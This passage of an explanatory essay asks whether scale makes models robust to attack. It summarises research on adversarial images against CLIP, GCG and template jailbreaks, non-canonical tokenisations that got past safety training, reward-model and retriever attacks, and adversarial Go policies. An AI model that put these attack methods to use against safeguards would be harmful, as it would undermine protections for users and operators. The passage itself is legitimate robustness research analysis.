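These examples don't justify leaving out the search for worst-case inputs, because the attackers in them all adapt. Spammers misspell the words that a filter looks for, and people who stream boxing matches try new distortions when the old ones stop working. Removing the limit on the size of the change also makes the attacker stronger, because every small perturbation is still allowed along with many large ones. A model's worst-case accuracy therefore can't be higher without the limit than with it, provided the attacker knows the same things in both cases.

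Gilmer and colleagues tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the perturbation limit it was trained to withstand. When they let an attacker change the background freely but not the digit, so that people could still read it, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across each digit at a random angle and position, and tried again if the network still classified it correctly. This attack requires no weights, gradients or knowledge of machine learning, and it typically succeeded within about six attempts. If they had drawn only one line on each digit and reported average accuracy, the network would have looked much safer.

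Gilmer and colleagues argue that people should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it causes more ordinary errors. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a section under his own name. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them. A network may have very few errors overall and still have one that a single gradient step reliably reaches. He suggests choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

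That estimate is easy to set up. If a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains g points on attacked ones, it makes fewer errors overall when the share of attacked pictures is above

c / (c + g)

For one defence, the paper puts this threshold at 7.1%. The same calculation can be done with the CLIP figures in the previous section. FARE, trained at 4/255, loses 4.5 points on clean ImageNet pictures and gains 33.3 under attack at that budget, so it raises overall accuracy if more than about 12% of the pictures are attacked. On the 13 other datasets it loses 12.0 points and gains 32.4, so the threshold is about 27%.

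Few people attack the software that sorts their own holiday photographs, so plain CLIP is the better choice for that use. The share of attacked pictures may also be tiny for a filter that blocks prohibited images, because most people upload ordinary ones. But the calculation counts every error equally, and the filter's operator may care far more about one prohibited image that gets through than about several harmless ones that are blocked.

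## The two measures in language models and Go programs

Language models also receive unfamiliar input, some of it accidental and some deliberate. Users make typing errors, or write in languages or about subjects that were rare in the training data. Researchers test how well a model handles such input by averaging its performance over text that they altered or collected without regard to that model. A fixed list of harmful requests is also an average-case test, even if the requests resemble an attacker's. In a worst-case test, the attacker repeatedly changes the text based on how the particular model responds.

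Text has no obvious equivalent of a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while adding a string of nonsense to the end may not change it. Researchers therefore limit the attacker in other ways, such as by the number of added characters, the number of attempts or the amount of computation, and the measured robustness can depend heavily on that limit.

### The same text in different pieces

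A language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, although the model's vocabulary usually allows many other splits. "Time" could also be split into "ti" and "me", or into four separate letters, but those splits will hardly ever have appeared in the model's training.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave models randomly chosen alternatives of this kind, leaving the text itself unchanged. Across 27 languages and six tasks, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its usual accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. They also compared three sizes of Qwen3. In this table, each loss is a share of the model's usual accuracy:

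| Model | Maths problems, usual tokens | Loss with random tokens | Reading questions, usual tokens | Loss with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 21.1% | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.3% | 16.2% | 65.3% | 10.8% |

The maths results are better evidence that size helps, because all three models have about the same usual accuracy. The smallest loses about 9.3 points and the largest 7.3. On the reading questions, every model loses about 7 points, and the relative loss shrinks only because the larger models have higher usual accuracy. Taori and colleagues invented effective robustness to deal with this problem in image models.

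Three sizes from one family is also a small sample. On the two multiple-choice tests in the comparison, the 4B model seemed to do more than a quarter better with random tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi attribute this to its failure to follow the answering instructions. Llama-3.1-8B loses twice as much as Qwen3-8B, so the difference between two models of similar size is larger than anything in the table.

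Ghosh and Jyothi then fine-tuned a model on English science questions, with up to 30 differently tokenised copies of each. This made the model better at the task but no less sensitive to tokenisation. Its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% with random tokenisation and from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual tokenisation, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%.

All these figures are averages over random draws. Geh and colleagues (2025) searched the possible tokenisations instead of sampling them at random. They found tokenisations of harmful requests in English that got past a model's safety training, again with the text unchanged. A model can therefore do well on most tokenisations of a sentence and still fail on one that an attacker finds.

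### Larger models against an attacker who searches

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how model size affects robustness to a searching attacker. It covers two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 is newer and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the tested sizes range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

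They turned these models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task. A classifier has a clear right answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The tasks were:

- deciding whether an email is spam (Spam) or a film review is positive (IMDB)
- judging an assistant's replies for helpfulness (Helpful) and harmlessness (Harmless)
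- checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch), or whether one word is longer than another (WordLength)
- refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT), the only task in which the model writes text, and one they gave only to Qwen2.5

Each attack added a short string of tokens to the input. One repeatedly tried random tokens, another (GCG) used the model's gradients to improve them, and a third (BEAST) searched without gradients. Howe and colleagues checked samples by hand to make sure the added string didn't change the right answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a model's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the result. They adjusted attack strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, which avoids the floor effect that made CLIP and an ordinary ResNet look alike.

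Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On the film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. For Qwen2.5, size had some benefit on film reviews and Harmless, none on Spam and no clear benefit on Helpful.

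These differences have little to do with ordinary accuracy. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98.0% of the unaltered emails correctly and the largest at least 99.0%, so one could not tell from those scores which was easier to attack.

StrongREJECT was the exception, since each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted attacks better than the one before. But the Qwen2.5 models were the only ones in the comparison with safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it. That explanation fits their adversarial training experiments, though they didn't test it directly on the Qwen models.

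### What attackers and defenders get for their compute

Howe and colleagues then asked how much each side gains from using more compute. The attacker's success rate rose smoothly with compute for every model and attack. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of searching to fool, while Qwen2.5 models took about the same number regardless of size. Each round takes more compute on a larger model because the attacker has to run the model.

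Howe and colleagues used the defender's compute for adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Against Pythia on Spam, an attack that had succeeded half the time succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as the original training.

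Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute, because each round took more. A large model that started out harder to fool kept its lead as training went on but didn't widen it.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute A needed for a 2% success rate against the defence compute D, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that

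A = c · Dˢ

where s is the slope. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double their spending each time the defender did. All the measured slopes were below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. For a model of any given size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their compute.

However, the lines for larger models were higher, so an attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from one family of models on one task and assumes that nobody finds a more efficient attack. They point out that more efficient defences exist, so the slopes could also change in the defender's favour.

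Their tests of unfamiliar attacks are a reason for caution. They trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the strings placed elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

### A weakness that grew with size

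Reward models are language models that score other models' answers. Developers use them to train chatbots to write answers that get high scores. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three sizes of one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. As far as they know, none of the three had adversarial training. For the edits in this table, an attack succeeds if a bad answer ends up with a higher score than a good one. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer succeeds if it raises the answer's score.

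| Size | Typing errors and word shuffling | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

Inserted sentences worked more than four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest. This is the only attack in the table that involves no search. Tamber and colleagues inserted randomly chosen sentences into each answer and reported the average, so the largest model did worse than the smallest on an average-case measure. The attacks in the other three columns searched for the most damaging edits, and the middle-sized model resisted those best. Three sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but neither pattern supports the idea that robustness simply grows with scale.

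A reward model can also come under attack when nobody means any harm, because training keeps changing the chatbot's answers to raise their scores and can find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with ordinary and with adversarially trained reward models, then used another language model as a judge to compare the results. In the four comparisons with an 8B model, the judge picked the chatbot trained with the adversarially trained reward model about 46% of the time and the other chatbot 39% to 43% of the time. The effect is small, but it suggests that worst-case robustness can affect how well a model does in ordinary use.

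### Does "Bigger Is Safer" test the worst case?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue for a general link between size and robustness. They study in-context learning, in which a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model works out the task from them. Their theory concerns a simplified model, a single layer of "linear attention" that predicts numbers. It limits the worst average error the model can have when an adversary shifts the whole distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ:

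worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + a small term

Here d is the number of input features, N is the number of examples, and m is the width of an attention head (one of the parts that relate tokens to one another). C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. The second term shrinks as m grows, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest shift a model can safely withstand grows in proportion to √m.

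The theory addresses a worst case, but it is weak evidence about large models in practice. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof through the paper's "scaling assumptions", and the lemma that is supposed to supply it contains no m. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a smaller limit for a wider model doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller. Real models also differ little in m. It ranges from 64 to 128 in the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which have 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, so the theory predicts a gain of at most 41% from head width alone.

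For the real models, Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt, so that a text marked "safe" became "unsafe". They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three random seeds. With eight examples, the share rose from 0.44 for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.51 for the 1.5B model and 0.59 for the 3B model.

This is an average over random seeds, not a worst case. A tester could easily find the worst case by trying all 70 ways to flip four of the eight labels on each question and keeping the most damaging one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't match the theory's adversary and call it a "qualitative stress test".

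The measure has other problems even as an average. A model that starts with higher accuracy has further to fall before it reaches 70%, and across the 21 models the correlation between ordinary accuracy and the tolerated share was 0.90. Models that started below 70% scored close to zero. Shares above 0.5 are also hard to interpret, partly because the stated range of the test ends at 0.5. Once more than half of the labels are wrong, a model that learns from the examples should give wrong answers, so one that still answers mostly correctly is presumably ignoring the examples and using what it already knew. Zhang and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness" on a different task. Among models that can do the task, the tolerated share mostly rises with size, but the 7B Qwen2.5 model did slightly worse than the 3B one.

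### Thinking for longer

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question, by having a reasoning model write more intermediate steps first. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which reports that more reasoning made their models harder to attack with text. In one test, they told the model to ignore everything between two markers and let an attacker write anything there. As the model reasoned for longer, the success rate of several attacks fell towards zero.

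The benefit was much smaller for pictures. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that altered images fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most. They suggest that reasoning can help a model follow an instruction such as "ignore small changes to the picture", but only if the model can still make sense of the attacked picture. If the attack has corrupted the image encoder's output, longer reasoning would not help, because the model would be reasoning about the wrong content.

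To test this, McDonald and colleagues used three versions of LLaVA, a chat assistant that processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder. One used plain CLIP, one used FARE, and one used ΔCLIP, with further adversarial training of the whole assistant. An attacker with full access altered a picture to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, first with a plain question and then with an extra passage repeated five times in the prompt.

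| Image encoder | Budget | Plain question | With the extra passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| ΔCLIP | 16/255 | no success in 100 steps | no success in 100 steps |
| Plain CLIP | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| ΔCLIP | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra passage helped most where the model was already fairly robust, as McDonald and colleagues had predicted. But it is a strange substitute for reasoning because it supplies the right answer. In their football example, the passage describes a round ball in the grass and includes an instruction to trust the text over the picture. Repeating the answer five times uses more compute, but a user who could supply it would not need to ask the model. The attack was also limited to 100 steps, which is modest given that Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 against LLaVA.

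McDonald and colleagues also tested real reasoning on a fixed set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool several models at once. They asked each assistant to choose from 30 labels, either immediately or after thinking step by step.

| Image encoder | Clean pictures, immediate answer | Clean pictures, with reasoning | Attacked pictures, immediate answer | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
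|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 6.5 points with plain CLIP and by 9.5 and 11 points with the defended encoders. Only the gains with the defended encoders were statistically significant, but with 200 pictures, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is just six pictures. Reasoning helped about as much or more on clean pictures, so the gap between clean and attacked accuracy hardly changed for the defended encoders and widened from 31.5 to 37.5 points for plain CLIP. The assistants mostly became better at naming pictures in general, attacked or not.

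Much larger assistants had the same problem. On a harder version with 1,000 labels, a 90-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on the clean pictures and 27.0% on the attacked ones. Reasoning raised the score on attacked pictures by half a percentage point.

The best support for the explanation comes from a reasoning model. McDonald and colleagues let it write thousands of tokens about each picture, which made it significantly more robust only after they had fine-tuned its image encoder against attacks. But they tested it on attack pictures computed for other models, and an attacker who could adapt to the reasoning model might do better.

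McDonald and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that more reasoning can also increase the risk from attacks when outsiders can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own. A longer chain of reasoning gives the attacker more text to influence, and an agent that uses tools may act on a mistake before it finishes reasoning.

### Counting the attacker's costs

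An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how much effort the attack took. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models asked to defame a public figure, one of which complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. After ten attempts both have a success rate of 100%, though the second took ten times the effort. Cryptographers have long rated a system by the work needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want to do the same for language models.

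They propose plotting risk against compute. For an attack that may take up to λ steps, the risk R(λ) is the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds within those steps. The compute C(λ) is the average number of arithmetic operations it uses per request, including those of any helper model that rewrites the request and of the model that judges the answers. Raising λ one step at a time traces a curve. They compare curves by the compute at which risk first reaches 50%.

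This table shows some of the results for two attacks, with compute in trillions of operations. The gradient attack is GCG, and the template attack disguises the request by putting it into a prewritten prompt, chosen at random each time.

| Model | Gradient attack, cost of 50% risk | Gradient attack, success within 10 steps | Template attack, cost of 50% risk | Template attack, success within 10 steps |
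|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after its first fine-tuning | not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute against the 7B Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5B one. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so the attack would take roughly 14 times as much compute even with the same number of steps. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, which also takes the defender more compute. Model size made little difference to how often the template attack succeeded.

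Training mattered at least as much. The two Tulu 3 models are the same size, but the template attack succeeded 50% of the time against the earlier version and 90% against the final one, which had two more stages of training. Safety training had mixed effects. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B reduced the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that rewrites the request, but raised it from 36% to 67% for the gradient attack.

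Ehghaghi and colleagues make a good case that forcing attackers to use more resources is a more realistic aim than perfect robustness. Still, arithmetic operations measure only part of what an attack requires. The template attack takes little compute because someone else already invented the disguises. A person who attacks a commercial chatbot by hand spends time and risks losing their account, and the curve includes neither. A transfer attack from a smaller model can also save compute, and in one of their tests it succeeded on 15% of requests. Each curve also describes a known attack, so the true risk at any given amount of compute may be higher, just as measured robust accuracy may be higher than accuracy under the worst possible attack.

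### One attempt and many

Repeated attempts alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

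A developer could accurately report that a model resists 99% of attacks, yet an attacker who has time to make many attempts could still expect to succeed. The template attack's 50% success rate against Tulu 3 after its first fine-tuning would correspond to only about 6.7% per attempt if every attempt had the same chance.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. An inserted sentence raised the largest reward model's score 2.01% of the time. If every answer were equally vulnerable, somebody who tried 100 sentences on one answer would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But if a few answers accounted for all the successes, trying more sentences on the others would achieve nothing. The average rate is consistent with both cases, so a developer who wants to know the risk from a persistent attacker has to directly measure success after many attempts.

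Where researchers have done this, the increase is often large. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a search query, by making small edits to an irrelevant passage to try to make it rank first. With up to 128 steps and 64 candidates at each step, they succeeded 9.28% of the time against an adversarially trained retriever. With up to 512 steps and 256 candidates at each step, or 16 times as many candidates in total, they succeeded 78.01% of the time. Against the undefended retriever, the same increase raised their success rate from 72.16% to 99.66%. The defence looked very strong under the smaller budget, but its main effect was to make the search take longer.

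Competitions have a similar effect because they pool many people's attempts. The combined success rate in Nasr and colleagues' contest, for example, is a poor guide to how often any one participant succeeded. For a company whose model answers the public, the combined rate is probably more useful than an individual's, especially if anyone who finds a working attack can share it.

### KataGo

It is hard to say how good a language model's average performance is, so a sceptic can always reply that a more capable model would resist the attack. Go removes most of that uncertainty. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, beats the best human players. A game of Go also has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge the result as they would when deciding whether a language model's answer was harmful.

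Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo didn't change during this training, so the adversary could learn to exploit its particular weaknesses. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Howe and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even superhuman systems can be beaten by simple attacks.

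Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it wins against KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same adversary also won games against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help.

KataGo trained by playing millions of games against itself, so it had already faced an opponent that was trying to win. But a copy of KataGo misjudges the same positions as KataGo, so it has no reason to steer towards them. Self-play taught KataGo to beat strong opponents that play roughly as it does. Its strength against them did not predict how it would do against an opponent that was looking for its mistakes.

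Researchers then knew exactly what the weakness was, which gave them an unusually good chance to repair it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was training on hand-constructed positions that contained the trap. The second was repeated adversarial training, in which the defender and a new adversary took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old architecture was causing the weakness.

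Some of the defences stopped the original adversary, but none stopped a new one trained to beat the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to avoid the versions from training but not the general rule, which a human player can grasp after seeing a game or two.

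## The argument that scale brings robustness, premise by premise

People who expect larger models to withstand attackers rarely write out their reasoning. A common version of it would go like this:

1. Larger pretrained models are more robust to natural distribution shifts.
2. Robustness is one property, so a model that has more of it on shifted pictures also has more of it against an attacker.
3. So models will become robust to attack as they grow.

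The argument fails because robustness isn't one property. Even if both premises were true, they would show only that scale makes models more robust, and an attacker can still succeed nearly every time against a more robust model.

### Larger models do cope better with new kinds of pictures

The premise about natural shifts is mostly true. When Goyal and colleagues made SEER about 14 times larger, its accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points on the shifted test sets and by only 1.3 points on ImageNet. Errors on shifted pictures also fall steadily as developers use more compute for CLIP models.

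It is less clear which kind of scale produces the gains. Taori and colleagues changed the amount of ImageNet data and found no change in effective robustness, and Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's gains to the choice of training pictures. In the tests on altered pictures in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the model with the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%, was DINOv2-G, which Meta trained on a curated set of unlabelled pictures. Google's SigLIP-SO400 models nearly matched it with about 155 times as much training data, but DINOv2-G is also the larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation. The premise therefore holds better for model size than for the amount of data, and better for plain accuracy than for effective robustness.

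### Robustness is not one property

The results for CLIP contradict the strict claim that robustness is one property. The ViT-L/14 model labels 89.1% of the ImageNet-R renditions correctly, but it labels none correctly when an attacker can change each brightness value by up to 4/255.

Across the 204 models in Taori and colleagues' collection, robustness to attack had almost no correlation with effective robustness on new photographs, and a slightly negative correlation with it on ObjectNet. This is evidence against even the looser claim that the two kinds of robustness tend to go together.

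In a more interesting version of the argument, both weaknesses have a single cause, such as relying on fine texture, that goes away as models get larger. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader claimed that excessive reliance on fine detail disappears at scale. Another asked whether scale was the cause, since developers have also been changing architectures and training methods to correct it.

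Even if scale is the cause, the argument still needs gains on natural shifts to bring resistance to attack. The evidence linking texture to attacks is limited and supports only the opposite inference, since adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and a few of them do better on renditions. CLIP is the obvious test of the step the argument needs. It recognises sketches, which have hardly any texture, but attackers still defeat it. A network that can use outlines can also use fine detail when a photograph supplies it, and an attacker only needs to corrupt that detail.

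None of this shows that larger models will stay easy to attack. It removes one reason for expecting otherwise, and there are better ones.

### Adversarial training does improve with scale

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that attacked models of different sizes. In vision, most of the encouraging results come from models trained against attacks.

Theory gives a reason to expect such training to need a lot of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simplified problem with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. One example can be enough to learn a classifier with high ordinary accuracy, but learning one that also withstands small ℓ∞ changes takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

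Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found a cheap way to supply the extra data:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled pictures.
2. They used it to guess labels for 500,000 similar pictures that had none.
3. They adversarially trained a new network on both sets.

The network beat the previous best robust accuracy by more than 5 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein later measured its robust accuracy at 59.5% with AutoAttack, so most of the gain was real.

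Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report a gain of roughly 10 points from pretraining in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They ran attacks during the pretraining as well as afterwards, so the result doesn't show that pretraining of the kind CLIP had makes a model harder to attack. Papers that cite this literature tend to omit that qualification. For example, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) summarises the work of Carmon and others as showing that scaling "unlabeled pretraining data" improves adversarial robustness in vision, but Carmon and colleagues used the unlabelled pictures for adversarial training rather than for pretraining in the usual sense.

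Network size matters too. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained increasingly deep networks on ImageNet against attacks with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary accuracy improves only marginally once a network is as deep as a ResNet-152, but accuracy under attack kept improving up to a ResNet-638, which is more than four times as deep. Their attacks tried to force one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error at all, so their scores aren't comparable with most others at that budget.

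Later ImageNet results show the same trend. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained several sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Going from the smallest (about 29 million parameters) to the largest (about 198 million) raised ordinary accuracy from 72.7% to 77.0%. The gain in accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was nearly twice as large, from 49.5% to 57.7%.

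The smallest of these networks has about a tenth as many parameters as the image encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14. It still labels about half the pictures correctly at an attack budget where plain CLIP labels none correctly. If size and data could substitute for adversarial training, CLIP should have been the more robust of the two.

Howe and colleagues found a similar split in language models, where size brought a weak and noisy benefit without adversarial training and a much clearer one with it.

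### How far can it go?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They also found that extra compute improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to find where the trend ends. They adversarially trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated images, then fitted curves to predict robust accuracy from network size, amount of data and image quality. They used the curves to allocate compute more efficiently, and their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. Adding data helped less when the images were low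 quality.

Bartoldson and colleagues' curves flatten near 90%, partly because of the test itself rather than a limit on what networks can learn. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, since people who looked at the attacked pictures that had fooled the best network couldn't recover all the original labels either. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, and changing every value by 8/255 is sometimes enough to turn it into a picture of something else or of nothing recognizable. The test still uses the original labels for those pictures, so a classifier could score 100% only by mislabeling what they now show.

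The gap that matters at this budget is therefore about 16 points, from 74% to 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that closing much of it by scaling alone is impractical. They could be wrong, since a better training method would change the curves. The curves also describe only one dataset. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites earlier work in which changes to the training data that kept its meaning drastically altered a network's robustness, even after retraining.

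These results support the claim that bigger networks and more good data make adversarial training work better. They give no direct reason to expect a larger model without such training to resist attack.

### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove a theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that gives a more general reason to connect size with robustness. The theorem concerns how steep a function has to be, so we first need some notation for steepness.

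The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. A small constant limits how far an attacker can move the output with a perturbation of a given size. If a classifier's score is a distance m from the point where the answer changes, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below m / Lip(f) can change the answer. The toy panda classifier had weights 2, −3 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is √(4 + 9 + 1) ≈ 3.74. With a score of 0.15, no perturbation shorter than about 0.04 can change its answer.

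Now take n training examples with d numbers each, and a model with p parameters. Suppose that the labels contain some unpredictable noise with variance σ², and that the model fits the training labels better than anyone could without memorising part of that noise, with an average squared error of at most σ² − γ. Then, with high probability,

Lip(f) ≥ c · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

where c stands for constants and logarithmic factors. Distances here are on a scale where a typical input has a length of about 1. The theorem also requires that the parameters aren't enormous, that small changes to them change the function only slightly, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This last condition means that any function that isn't steep takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens with bell-curve data in many dimensions.

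Leaving out the constants, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Pick one function with a Lipschitz constant of at most L before looking at the data. Because it is nearly constant on typical inputs, it can hardly follow the random noise in n labels. The chance that it does is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions.
3. For even one of them to fit the noise, their number has to make up for that tiny chance, so p must be at least about nd/L².
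4. Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

Merely memorising n labels takes about n parameters. Doing it with a function that is nowhere steep takes about d times as many.

For ImageNet's usual training set, n is 1,281,167 and d is 150,528, so nd is about 193 billion. This table shows how the factor √(nd/p) shrinks as the network grows:

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 25 million (about a ResNet-50) | 88 |
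| 1 billion | 14 |
| 10 billion | 4.4 |
| 193 billion | 1 |

Only the proportions mean much, because the formula doesn't specify the constants. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, and Bubeck and Sellke discuss using a smaller "effective" dimension instead. If that were a tenth of d, the figure in the last row would be 19 billion parameters. With either dimension, the networks in most research on defences are small by this standard.

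### Why a large network can still be fragile

The theorem shows that a model must be large to fit its data without being steep, but not that a large model will avoid being steep. If a fragile network were given a billion extra weights that didn't affect its output, it would have enough parameters to satisfy the law, but every adversarial example would still work.

Size brings robustness only if training also finds one of the smooth functions that a large network can represent. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but doesn't penalise steepness between them. Adversarial training does penalise steepness, at least near those images, which may be why it benefits so much from larger networks.

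Using the theorem to support "scale" in general is also a problem, because n and p have opposite effects on the bound. Doubling both the training data and the parameters leaves the bound unchanged, and adding only data makes it worse. For CLIP's 400 million pictures, nd is about 60 trillion, far more than the number of parameters in any CLIP model. This doesn't prove that CLIP must be fragile, because the bound applies only to models that have memorised some of the noise in their labels, and a model trained on so many captions may not have done so.

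The Lipschitz constant is also only a rough measure of robustness. It is the network's steepest slope over all inputs, including ones that look nothing like pictures, but an attacker limited to small changes has to stay near real pictures. A network could therefore be steep far from real pictures and still be hard to attack. The theorem gives a plausible reason why small networks have struggled, but it doesn't prove that they must fail or that large ones will succeed.

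### Do failed defences on small networks tell us anything?

In 2022, two people argued about whether scale brings robustness in the comments on an essay about AI risk. One had remarked that adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve than the ordinary kind, and that the problem doesn't simply go away with scale.

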